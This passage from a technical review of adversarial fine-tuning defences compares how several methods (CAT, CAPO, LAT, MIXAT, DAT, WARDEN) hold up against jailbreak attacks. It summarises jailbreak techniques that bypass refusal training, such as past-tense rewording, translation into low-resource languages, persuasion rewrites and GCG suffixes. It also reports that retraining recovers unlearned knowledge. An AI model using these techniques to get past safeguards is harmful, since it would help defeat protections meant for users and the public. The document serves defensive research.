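A separate utility loss trains the language model without the harmful weight change, so that the attack doesn't interfere with learning to be useful.

The team then fine-tuned ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on data that was 20% harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 38.1% of test requests after standard training, 8.8% with an earlier defence called Booster and 5.9% with AntiDote. For the largest model, the figures were 44.2%, 13.5% and 9.8%. AntiDote did best on most models, but Booster's rate was slightly lower on Aya 8B. Booster also did better after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. These results contradict the team's statement that AntiDote always had the lowest rate.

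Sanyal and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, and independent tests of similar defences have been discouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine retraining and tampering attacks to 21 models and found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful. It also cites an earlier observation that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also concludes that simple attacks defeat such defences. Showing that resistance lasts therefore requires outside tests with attacks that the defence's developers did not choose.

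### Is the ability ever gone?

A model that can't produce a harmful answer would be safe whatever the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to testing this in their experiments on *unlearning*, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model.

The team first had Llama 2 unlearn the Harry Potter books. They started with an existing method that trains the model on versions of the text without the distinctive names and details. They then added an away loss, which penalizes the model for predicting the original text, and latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the attack changes the hidden states to make the original text more likely. To check whether the knowledge had merely become harder to reach, they also asked about the books in Spanish, used jailbreak prompts, and supplied summaries of the books. With summaries, the familiarity score was 0.58 for the original model, 0.12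 after unlearning with the away loss, and 0.04 with LAT. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.9%.

They next tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr 7B, and tested the result with multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. One method, which lowered the probability of text on these subjects, reduced biology accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%, or to 26.9% when combined with LAT. They then trained each model for up to 20 updates on the same two texts from the removed material. Biology accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

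A model can't learn the answers to a thousand questions from two texts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Across all the methods and subjects in this test, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not delete it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the computations behind harmful behaviour.

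Another approach is to keep the model from learning the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters the data used in a model's initial training to make downloadable models resist tampering. This could work better than removing the ability later. The story-writing model that had never seen a plot twist had to learn twists from the beginning, while the fine-tuned model only had to start using them again.

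## What makes the training unstable, and what steadies it?

The results so far come mostly from training runs that worked. Other runs produce a model that refuses every request, loses much of its general ability, or is far easier to attack than an earlier model trained with the same code. Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of the losses, and others from how the attack and the training affect each other.

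### The best attack keeps changing

Ordinary fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so the loss on them usually falls steadily. In adversarial fine-tuning, the best attack changes as the model's weights change, so training lowers the loss and the next search for attacks raises it again.

A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. The model controls *w*, the attacker controls δ, and the loss is *w*δ. If both take a small gradient step of size η at the same time, then

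$$w' = w-\eta\delta,\qquad \delta'=\delta+\eta w,\qquad w'^2+\delta'^2=(1+\eta^2)(w^2+\delta^2)$$

The model is safe at *w* = 0, where no choice of δ raises the loss. But every round moves *w* and δ slightly further from the point where both are zero. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 rounds, even though each side always steps in the direction that helps it at that moment.

If the attacker instead finishes its search before each update and picks the best δ between −1 and 1, the loss is the size of *w*. Each update then moves *w* 0.1 closer to zero, until it jumps back and forth near zero. A smaller step makes the jumps smaller. Language models are much more complicated, but the example suggests why the attacks used in training should be strong and up to date.

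*MIXAT* tested the second condition with a static version of its method, which generated all the attacks on the original model before training. The usual version computes its embedding attacks against the current weights. Switching to the static version raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. It also raised PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 from 2.5% to 30%.

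Part of the difference on Llama 3 may be because the static version was less cautious overall. It answered 56% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal, while the usual version answered 40%. On Zephyr, the two versions answered almost the same share of XSTest prompts, so outdated attacks are a more likely explanation there. However, Zephyr's difference of ten percentage points on the 40 test requests amounts to only four requests.

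Zhang and colleagues found that even with recomputed attacks, the loss spiked occasionally in individual batches as it fell over time. These spikes are hard to interpret because the loss can rise either when the model gets worse or when the search finds a better attack. Likewise, a low loss may only mean that the search failed. Developers therefore have to test saved versions of the model with separate attacks to find out whether a run is going well.

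### A loss without a floor

CAT's away loss is log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the harmful answer, and R2D2's is −log(1 − *p*). Both fall as *p* falls, but their gradients are largest at different values of *p*.

Suppose the harmful answer is a single token. The model gives each token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the harmful token's logit and *C* is the combined contribution of all the other tokens, then

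$$p=\frac{e^z}{e^z+C},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

The gradients of the two losses with respect to *z* are therefore

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p,\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=p$$

| Probability of the harmful answer | Gradient of log *p* | Gradient of −log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When the away loss is log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the harmful answer, its gradient with respect to the logit is weakest when that answer is almost certain and strongest when it has nearly disappeared. The gradient never fades, because log *p* can fall without limit. The toward loss's gradient shrinks to zero as the refusal becomes certain. Late in training, the away loss can therefore cause most of the change in the weights, even though the harmful answer is already very unlikely. Ordinary answers get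 worse as a side effect because they depend on the same weights. This may be why Jain and colleagues' 2023 attempt to lower the probability of harmful answers left a model repeating "cannot" or "harm".

Xhonneux and colleagues could not get a model that was both robust and useful with −log(1 − *p*), even though by this reasoning it should be the safer choice. They did not explain the failure.

One possible reason is the length of the harmful text. If its tokens have probabilities *p*ᵢ and the whole text has probability *P*, the gradient on the logit of token *i* is 1 − *p*ᵢ for log *P*, but

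$$\frac{P(1-p_i)}{1-P}$$

for −log(1 − *P*). Suppose the text has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The whole text then has a probability of only 0.012. The gradients are 0.2 for the first loss and about 0.002 for the second, which would hardly change the model even though it is likely to write each harmful token. A program that applies the second loss to each token separately would avoid this problem.

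The fading loss can work in other settings. Sheshadri and colleagues used it for LAT, and their Llama 3 model lost only 2.5 percentage points on MMLU. The stability of an away loss evidently depends on the rest of the training too.

### Collapse into refusal

A model can satisfy the toward and away losses by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments, where the away loss tended to dominate training. When that loss reached extreme values, models generally stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems.

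CAT's main remedy, besides training on ordinary conversations, is a cutoff *c* for each of these losses. If *L* is the original loss, the program uses

$$L_{\text{cut}}=\begin{cases}L & \text{if } L>c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L & \text{if } L\le c\end{cases}$$

For the away loss, the cutoff *c* is usually −5. Below it, the gradient is a thousand times smaller, so if the loss falls from −5 to −8, the value being minimised falls only from −5 to −5.003. For the toward loss, *c* is 0.5, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 61%. The formula printed in the paper has the inequalities reversed, which would weaken the losses when they matter most, but the paper's description matches the version given here.

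Another remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For an ordinary prompt *u*, with *p*₀ for the original model's next-token probabilities and *p*<sub>θ</sub> for the trained model's, the penalty is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_w p_0(w\mid u)\,\log\frac{p_0(w\mid u)}{p_\theta(w\mid u)}$$

Suppose a user asks for a story. The original model begins its reply with "Once" with probability 0.7, "The" with probability 0.25 and "Sorry" with probability 0.05. The penalty is zero if training leaves these probabilities unchanged, and about 1.45 if it changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

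CAT's utility loss can be above zero even when the model hasn't changed. If the example answer begins with "Once", the unchanged model's loss is 0.36, so training will keep raising that word's probability. The model gradually comes to respond more like the example conversations, even where the adversarial training has done no damage. Xhonneux and colleagues list this as a possible drawback of CAT. A KL penalty instead preserves the model's original behaviour, including its faults, but only on prompts similar to those in the penalty's training data.

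CAPO deals with collapse through the shape of its preference loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}}$$

where *h*, as in CAPO's loss, measures how far the preference for the refusal has grown. The DPO loss keeps falling as *h* grows, so a stronger preference always earns a lower loss. CAPO's squared loss, which comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a definite target instead. If the target is 2 and *h* reaches 10, the DPO loss still pushes it slightly upwards, while the IPO loss pushes it strongly back.

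There is some evidence that this helps. Xhonneux and colleagues asked their models 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format. Phi-3-Mini refused 20 of them after CAT and 2 after CAPO, while Gemma 2B refused 5 after CAT and none after CAPO. But the target applies only to harmful prompts, so the IPO loss cannot guarantee that the model will answer harmless ones.

### Attacks on the reference model

CAPO's reference model, the copy of the original that serves as the standard for *h*, receives the unaltered prompt, while the trained model receives the attacked one. Xhonneux and colleagues found that giving both models the same input made training unstable when they used DPO. They suspect that the reference model provides a sensible standard on an unaltered prompt because its probabilities for the safe answer are roughly right.

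The earlier CAPO example shows how an attack could make that standard unreliable. There, the reference model favoured the refusal by a ratio of 6, so the trained model had to reach a ratio of about 44. Under attack, the reference model might give the refusal a probability of 0.05 and the harmful text 0.5, a ratio of 0.1. The target ratio would then be only about 0.7, so the trained model could meet it while still preferring the harmful text. The target would also change with every new attack. Xhonneux and colleagues give no figures for the failed runs, so it is unclear how serious the instability was or whether the IPO loss would have reduced it.

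### Training without the limits

CAT uses cutoffs to limit the losses and ε to limit the size of the attack. Hu and colleagues removed both limits in 2026 and reported that this helped.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT's embedding attack to prompts that another language model has generated. They also made three changes to CAT itself:

- They replaced the utility loss with a KL penalty.
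- They removed the cutoffs, which they found improved robustness.
- They set the limit on the attack's size so high that it had no effect. The number of attack steps, 20 or 40, became the only restraint. Each step had a size of 0.1, compared with 0.001 or 0.0001 in the original CAT.

The baseline, CAT retrained with the same changes, tests training without the limits. On Llama 3 8B, this training cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4% and PAIR's from 30% to 13%, while the MMLU score stayed almost the same at 63.7%. The model became more cautious but did not refuse everything, answering 46% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 66%.

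This is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings that the away loss takes over without a cutoff and that a large ε quickly makes models less useful. The KL penalty may explain the difference, because it can limit damage to ordinary answers that the cutoffs would otherwise have to prevent. Half of Hu and colleagues' training examples were ordinary prompts, which may also have helped. They call the benefit of their changes preliminary and do not report each change's effect separately. Training the same model with and without cutoffs, and with and without the KL penalty, would show whether the cutoffs are still needed.

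DAT's theory requires a limit on the loss. A theorem in the paper compares the average loss on generated prompts with the average loss on all the natural prompts that could lead to harmful answers. The difference is at most 2*M*τ, where *M* is the largest absolute value the loss can take and τ measures how much the generated prompts differ from natural ones. If *M* is 5 and τ is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. But log *p* has no lower limit, so *M* is infinite and the theorem doesn't limit the difference. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would fix this, but they removed very similar cutoffs, so the theorem doesn't cover the training they ran.

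### Overfitting to the attack

Image classifiers show two further kinds of failure. One, *catastrophic overfitting*, occurs in training with one-step attacks, which change the input in a single large step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run where this happened around the 13th pass through the training data. Suddenly, accuracy rose on images altered by the one-step attack and fell on test images altered by a ten-step attack. The network had overfitted to the weaker one-step attack rather than simply memorising its training images, since it also did better against that attack on new images.

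A one-step attack works well if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. During training, the loss can become so curved that one large step overshoots the inputs that fool the network, though an attacker who takes smaller steps can still find them. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), overly large steps reduced accuracy under a multi-step attack to almost zero. Networks trained only on images with large gradients also collapsed this way, but those trained only on images with small gradients did not. To prevent the collapse, the paper adapts the step size to each image.

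A remedy that takes less compute is to add random noise to the attack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) credits this to Wong and colleagues (2020) and notes that even a later version of it fails when the allowed changes are larger.

*Robust overfitting*, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020, can also affect training with stronger, multi-step attacks. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. The two failures may be related, since *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) found that when either one begins, the network abruptly becomes very confident about certain attacked images.

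So far there is little sign of either problem in language models, but few experiments have looked for them. Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step version of CAPO protected Gemma 2B well against GCG, a many-step attack that would probably still have had a high success rate if training had collapsed as it did in vision. But they tried only one attack size, and the vision results suggest that the danger grows with attack size.

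The closest evidence on robust overfitting comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which trained models of several sizes against attacks in repeated rounds. Robustness kept improving with more rounds, until attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time at every size. The models also resisted a stronger version of the training attack. The tasks included recognising spam, which has only two possible answers, so a chatbot might behave differently.

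Tests on chatbots are less clear. *MIXAT* reports results for Zephyr trained with CAT for two and five passes through the data. After two passes, 75% of requests could be broken by at least one attack, compared with 67.5% after five, so extra training did not make the model easier to attack. In Lan and colleagues' rerun of R2D2, by contrast, newly generated GCG attacks succeeded more often after 500 updates than after 250. Older attacks also succeeded more often, so robust overfitting may not be the cause. The model had refused harmless requests early in training, and it may have become easier to attack as it recovered from that.

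### Sensitivity to settings

Adversarial fine-tuning has more settings than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer using CAT has to choose the attack's size, step length and number of steps, the weights of three losses, two cutoffs and the share of ordinary data. Xhonneux and colleagues expected better settings alone to considerably improve the balance between robustness and usefulness. They used different values for different models, and their paper is inconsistent or incomplete about some of them. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini, the main text gives ε as 0.1, but the list of CAT settings gives 0.3. For CAPO on Mistral, the value of β is a placeholder, "X".

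LAT is the clearest example of how much can go wrong. No LAT-trained Zephyr model was publicly available, so the *MIXAT* team used the official code to train two versions, one with a KL penalty and the other with a utility loss on example answers. It also retrained Llama 3 and compared the result with the model that LAT's developers had released. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science, and the last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded. All figures are percentages.

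| Model | Version | ARC-Easy score | XSTest requests answered | Worst-case ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 81.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with KL penalty | 50.3 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | LAT with utility loss | 31.7 | 38.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 79.1 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, released model | 73.1 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT, retrained | 57.9 | 84.4 | 67.5 |
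| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 83.8 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LAT, retrained | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

Both Zephyr models lost much of their ability to answer science questions. The version with the KL penalty still answered most harmless requests but gained almost no protection. The version with the utility loss was more robust, but it scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The same code did far less damage to Qwen2.5, which lost only two points on ARC-Easy.

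*MIXAT* reports that LAT was difficult to tune on Zephyr because small gains in robustness consistently came with a large loss of usefulness. The MIXAT team was testing a competitor to its own method, and LAT's developers might have found better settings. The Llama 3 model they released did well in the same tests, so the robustness they reported is not in doubt, but other researchers could not reproduce it from the published code.

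Numerical precision may also matter. Developers often save memory with quantisation, which stores each weight using fewer bits. *MIXAT* normally trained and tested its models with 4-bit weights. When it trained Zephyr with CAT at full precision but still ran the finished model with 4-bit weights, the worst-case ASR rose from 67.5% to 87.5%. *MIXAT* made only one such comparison for CAT, so chance may explain part of the difference.

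A developer can correct some badly chosen settings after training. Adversarial fine-tuning usually leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, which the developer can then multiply by a constant. Setting the constant to zero restores the model's original behavior. In the *MIXAT* tests on Zephyr, larger constants made attacks less successful, but values above 1 made the model refuse many harmless requests. For the *MIXAT* model, values between 0.5 and 1 gave good protection with few side effects. This adjustment takes no further training, but it cannot fix a run that damaged the model's abilities more than it improved robustness.

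### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can produce different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. *MIXAT* reports three runs that trained Zephyr with its method and differed only in the seed. For all three models, 12.5% of the harmful requests succeeded under at least one attack, and average scores on three multiple-choice tests stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%. But the models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a difference that the other scores would not have revealed.

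The team also trained ten versions of Zephyr, varying the proportion of rewritten prompts from 10% to 100%. The worst-case ASR varied between 5% and 22.5% with no clear trend, and the share of XSTest requests answered ranged from 41% to 94%. Since the seed alone can change the share answered by 26 points, one run per setting is not enough to find the best proportion of rewritten prompts.

Measuring robustness adds more randomness. Most attacks choose tokens or wordings partly at random, so they can find different prompts each time. The team attacked the same three models three times each:

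| Zephyr model | PAIR success in three tests (%) | Worst-case ASR in three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5, 90.0, 95.0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| CAT | 42.5, 17.5, 5.0 | 70.0, 40.0, 55.0 |
| *MIXAT* | 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 12.5, 17.5, 15.0 |

The results for the CAT model vary the most. Some of this variation is expected, because chance has the greatest effect when an attack succeeds about half the time. With 40 independent requests and a true success rate of 22%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The standard deviation for PAIR was 19 points, so something must have made whole tests easier or harder. The study does not identify the cause. In a larger test with 240 requests, PAIR succeeded 20.8% of the time, close to its average in the three smaller tests.

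In the LAT results, the retrained Llama 3 model's worst-case ASR was 27.5 points higher than the released model's. Chance in the attacks could explain some of that difference, since repeated attacks on a single CAT model gave results 30 points apart. But chance cannot explain the fall in the ARC-Easy score from 73.1% to 57.9%, because that test involves no random choices.

Randomness from a model's initial training may matter even more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with one billion weights each. The models came from three initial training runs on each of 25 collections of text, followed by two separate runs of ordinary safety training on each resulting model. The researchers gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

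Changing only the safety-training seed had almost no effect on which prompts worked, with a correlation of 0.984 between two such models. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different initial training runs on the same text, and to 0.779 when the text also differed. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new initial training run. The safety-training seed had more effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for 19% of the variation between models.

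Chang and colleagues did not use adversarial fine-tuning, and their models were small. But most studies of adversarial fine-tuning test their methods on a few widely used models, each from a single initial run. If the same pattern holds for these models, repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds would not show how well the method works on a model with different weaknesses. Measuring that would require base models from several initial runs, which few researchers can afford to train.

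### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

WARDEN (Zhang et al., 2026) keeps the attack and the individual losses of CAT, CAPO or MIXAT but combines those losses differently to give difficult examples more influence.

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case over a range of possible data. For each batch, WARDEN chooses the weights on the examples that make the average loss as high as possible, while keeping them fairly close to equal. If *P* gives every example the same weight and *Q* is the new weighting, the objective is

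$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

The KL divergence, a measure from information theory, compares the two weightings here and not two models. The radius γ limits how far *Q* may move from equal weights, and κ adds a small penalty that prevents numerical problems. Searching over all possible weightings would be awkward, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the inner maximum equals a minimum over a single number λ. For *B* examples with losses *L*ᵢ, it is

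$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\gamma+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)\right\}$$

Each example then has a weight proportional to exp(*L*ᵢ/(λ + κ)). Suppose a batch contains three easy examples with a loss of 0.2 and a hard one with a loss of 2. Ordinary averaging gives each a weight of 25%. If λ + κ is 10, the hard example's weight rises only to 29%. If λ + κ is 1, the weight is 67%, and if λ + κ is 0.1, it is almost 100%. With γ and κ both at 0.1, the best value of λ + κ is about 1.9, which gives the hard example a weight of 46%.

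Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of setting λ: learning it gradually along with the model's weights, and recalculating the best value for each batch. The table gives the average ASR over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, followed by the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, both in per cent.

| Model and method | Without WARDEN | λ learned | λ recalculated |
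|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.9 / 100 | 6.3 / 97.5 |
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0 / 100 | 5.6 / 95 | 5.8 / 95 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 10.6 / 97.5 | 7.8 / 97.5 | 6.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 6.3 / 100 | 0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6 / 97.5 | 19.8 / 55 | 12.1 / 47.5 |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1 / 97.5 | 38.6 / 95 | 20.6 / 95 |
| Llama 2, CAPO | 0 / 85 | 0.3 / 97.5 | 0.1 / 97.5 |

WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate wherever there was much room for improvement, which is good evidence that training should give hard examples more weight. The largest gain without much over-refusal was on Mistral with CAPO. On Zephyr with CAPO and in one version of Llama 3, greater robustness came with many more refusals of harmless requests, so WARDEN's weighting does not prevent collapse and may sometimes encourage it.

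Many of the other gains are only a few points and come from single runs with 40 harmful requests. The tests also left out PAIR and TAP, two of the attacks that worked best against CAT models in the *MIXAT* tests.

The weighting can also be too strong. On Mistral with CAPO, protection was best with γ at about 0.1 and worsened at higher values, probably because a few examples then dominated each update. Fixing λ at 5 gave an average ASR of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues chose γ separately for each combination of model and method, from 0.05 to 0.8, and κ varied from 0.053 to 0.5. WARDEN reduces one weakness of adversarial fine-tuning, but developers have two more settings to tune.

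## Why do trained models still fail on attacks they have not seen?

In its developers' tests, R2D2 resisted most GCG attacks but fewer than half of TAP attacks. Hu and colleagues trace failures of this kind to two errors. A *search error* occurs when the training program misses the worst small change to a training prompt, so the model never learns to resist it. A *coverage error* occurs when the training prompts leave out whole kinds of requests that people might naturally write. Searching harder around the existing prompts does not fix a coverage error.

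In symbols, let *q* be the natural prompts that could lead to harmful answers and *D* the prompts used in training. Let ℓ\*(*x*) be the highest loss that any allowed change to prompt *x* could cause, and ℓ̂(*x*) the highest loss that the search found. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\ell^*]-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell]}_{\text{search error}}$$

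Suppose training ends with an average loss of 0.3. A longer search around the same prompts finds changes that raise the loss to 0.5, and the average loss over all natural prompts is 2.5. The search error is then 0.2 and the coverage error is 2.0, so more attack steps in training would barely help.

The two errors leave a model open to different attacks. A GCG suffix exploits the weights of one model and often fails on others, while a natural rewording may work on many models because they learned from much of the same text.

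### Changes of tense and language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used another model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against R2D2 rose from 23% for direct requests to 98%. With a stricter judge, it rose from 21% to 56%. Some of this increase may come from the extra attempts, but the change of tense also matters, since a single rewording succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time, compared with 1% for direct requests.

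Questions about the future worked almost as well on R2D2, at 94%, so its weakness isn't specific to the past tense. On most models, the attack did worst on topics such as harassment, where requests tend to contain more words that signal harm. This suggests the models had learned to recognise harmful requests partly by their wording.

Developers can easily close the gap once they know about it, but they can't train a model against a rewording that nobody has thought of yet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

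Attackers can exploit a similar gap by translating harmful requests. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests in English succeeded on GPT-4 less than 1% of the time, but trying several languages with little available text raised the rate to about 79%. Widely used languages had much lower success rates.

These experiments show that natural rewordings get past training, but not that more varied training data would stop them. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHASE* by training the same Llama 3.1 model in the same way on two sets of attacks, one from PAIR and one from an attacker that had discovered its own rewordings. They scored responses by how specific and convincing the harmful content was. Averaged over five kinds of attack, training on PAIR's prompts cut this score by 28.6% and training on the other set cut it by 43.2%. The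 model trained on PAIR's prompts did well against PAIR but much worse against the other attacks. Even the better model became slightly more vulnerable to translated requests on one of the two test sets.

By contrast, *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports little benefit from training on varied attacks. Its defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on three kinds of attack. Varied attacks may therefore matter less for a method that changes only a few parts of the model. However, the result does not rule out gaps in coverage, because an average can hide one attack that works well.

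### MIXAT: embedding attacks on rewritten prompts

CAT trains only on small changes to plain harmful requests. MIXAT first rewrites the request, then attacks the embeddings of the rewritten version. If *R*(*x*) is the set of rewritings of request *x*, the allowed set is

$$S_{\text{MIXAT}}=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The rewritings come from PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, which take little compute to run. For each batch, the program picks either rewritten or plain requests with equal probability. It then runs ten steps of the embedding attack and updates the weights with the same three losses as CAT.

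*MIXAT* evaluates the method mainly by its worst-case attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. It tests 40 harmful requests, both unmodified and with six attacks: PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The table gives the worst-case ASR in per cent.

| Model | No defence | CAT | PAP rewritings only | MIXAT | MIXAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
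| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 52.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | – |

The figure for Zephyr is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15.0% in its table, a difference of one request. The claim in the paper's summary that MIXAT keeps the worst-case attack success rate below 20% is also false for Llama 3 and Mistral. MIXAT still improves on CAT by a large margin on every model, more than random variation in the attacks could plausibly explain.

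Most of the improvement depends on combining the two kinds of attack in training. Training on PAP's rewritings alone stopped nearly all PAP attacks on Zephyr, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. On Qwen2.5 32B, the same training raised AutoDAN's success rate from 17.5% to 55%. CAT had the opposite weakness on Zephyr, where PAIR succeeded on 55% of requests and GCG on 12.5%.

*MIXAT* also tests a version that switches between the two kinds of attack without combining them in one prompt. That version had a worst-case ASR of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, compared with 15% and 25% for MIXAT. Switching between the attacks gives much of the benefit, and applying the embedding attack to rewritten prompts adds more.

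The static version of MIXAT, which generated its attacks only once, had a worst-case attack success rate 10 percentage points higher than regular MIXAT on Zephyr and 30 points higher on Llama 3 (27.5 according to the paper's text). On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 22.5% to 40% for GCG and from 0% to 25% for human-written jailbreaks. Both versions used the same kinds of rewriting, so the search error is the more likely cause of the difference.

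### What MIXAT costs

*MIXAT* estimates the price of each training run in dollars, based on processor rental prices. For models trained on two types of processor, the table gives both prices.

| Model | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | MIXAT | MIXAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 192.0 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 or 11.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 32.3 | 7.1 | 8.3 or 21.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | 56.7 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 242.7 |
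| Qwen2.5 32B | – | 113.3 | – | 52.7 | – |

MIXAT takes less time to train than CAT because it runs for 300 updates instead of 760, although each update takes longer (about 48 seconds on Zephyr, compared with 32 for CAT on the same processors). A shortened CAT run on Zephyr had a worst-case ASR of 75%, so CAT's longer training does not explain its weaker results. Generating the PAP rewritings costs less than a dollar per run.

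Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples halved Zephyr's worst-case ASR, from 15% to 7.5%, or three requests out of 40. It also made the run more than seven times as expensive, even with GCG limited to 100 steps. The most expensive run in the table cost $242.70, which is little compared with the cost of developing a language model. The price matters more to researchers who need many runs to choose settings, or to developers who want to train much larger models.

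### DAT: prompts generated from harmful answers

MIXAT still depends on a human-written list of persuasion strategies. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, instead starts from a harmful answer and generates many prompts that might naturally come before it.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it poorly suited to this task. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so the program can fix the answer and let the model generate the prompt. The method has four steps:

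1. For each harmful target text, LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion weights, generates 1,000 possible prompts.
2. The program runs these prompts on the model that it is going to train, and a judge scores how harmful each response is.
3. It keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each target, 1,600 in total.
4. During training, it computes CAT's embedding attack on these prompts against the current weights.

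With *t* for the harmful text, *r* for the refusal and *u* for an ordinary prompt, DAT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid t)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

Here *p*<sub>diff</sub> is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts. Averaging over its prompts is meant to reduce the coverage error, and maximizing over δ is meant to reduce the search error. The last term is the KL penalty, with weight λ.

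### What the bound assumes

Hu and colleagues support the use of generated prompts with the bound 2*M*τ introduced earlier, which they write as 2*M*ε. *M* limits the size of the loss, and τ is the average total variation distance between generated and natural prompts. For a single harmful answer *t*, this distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

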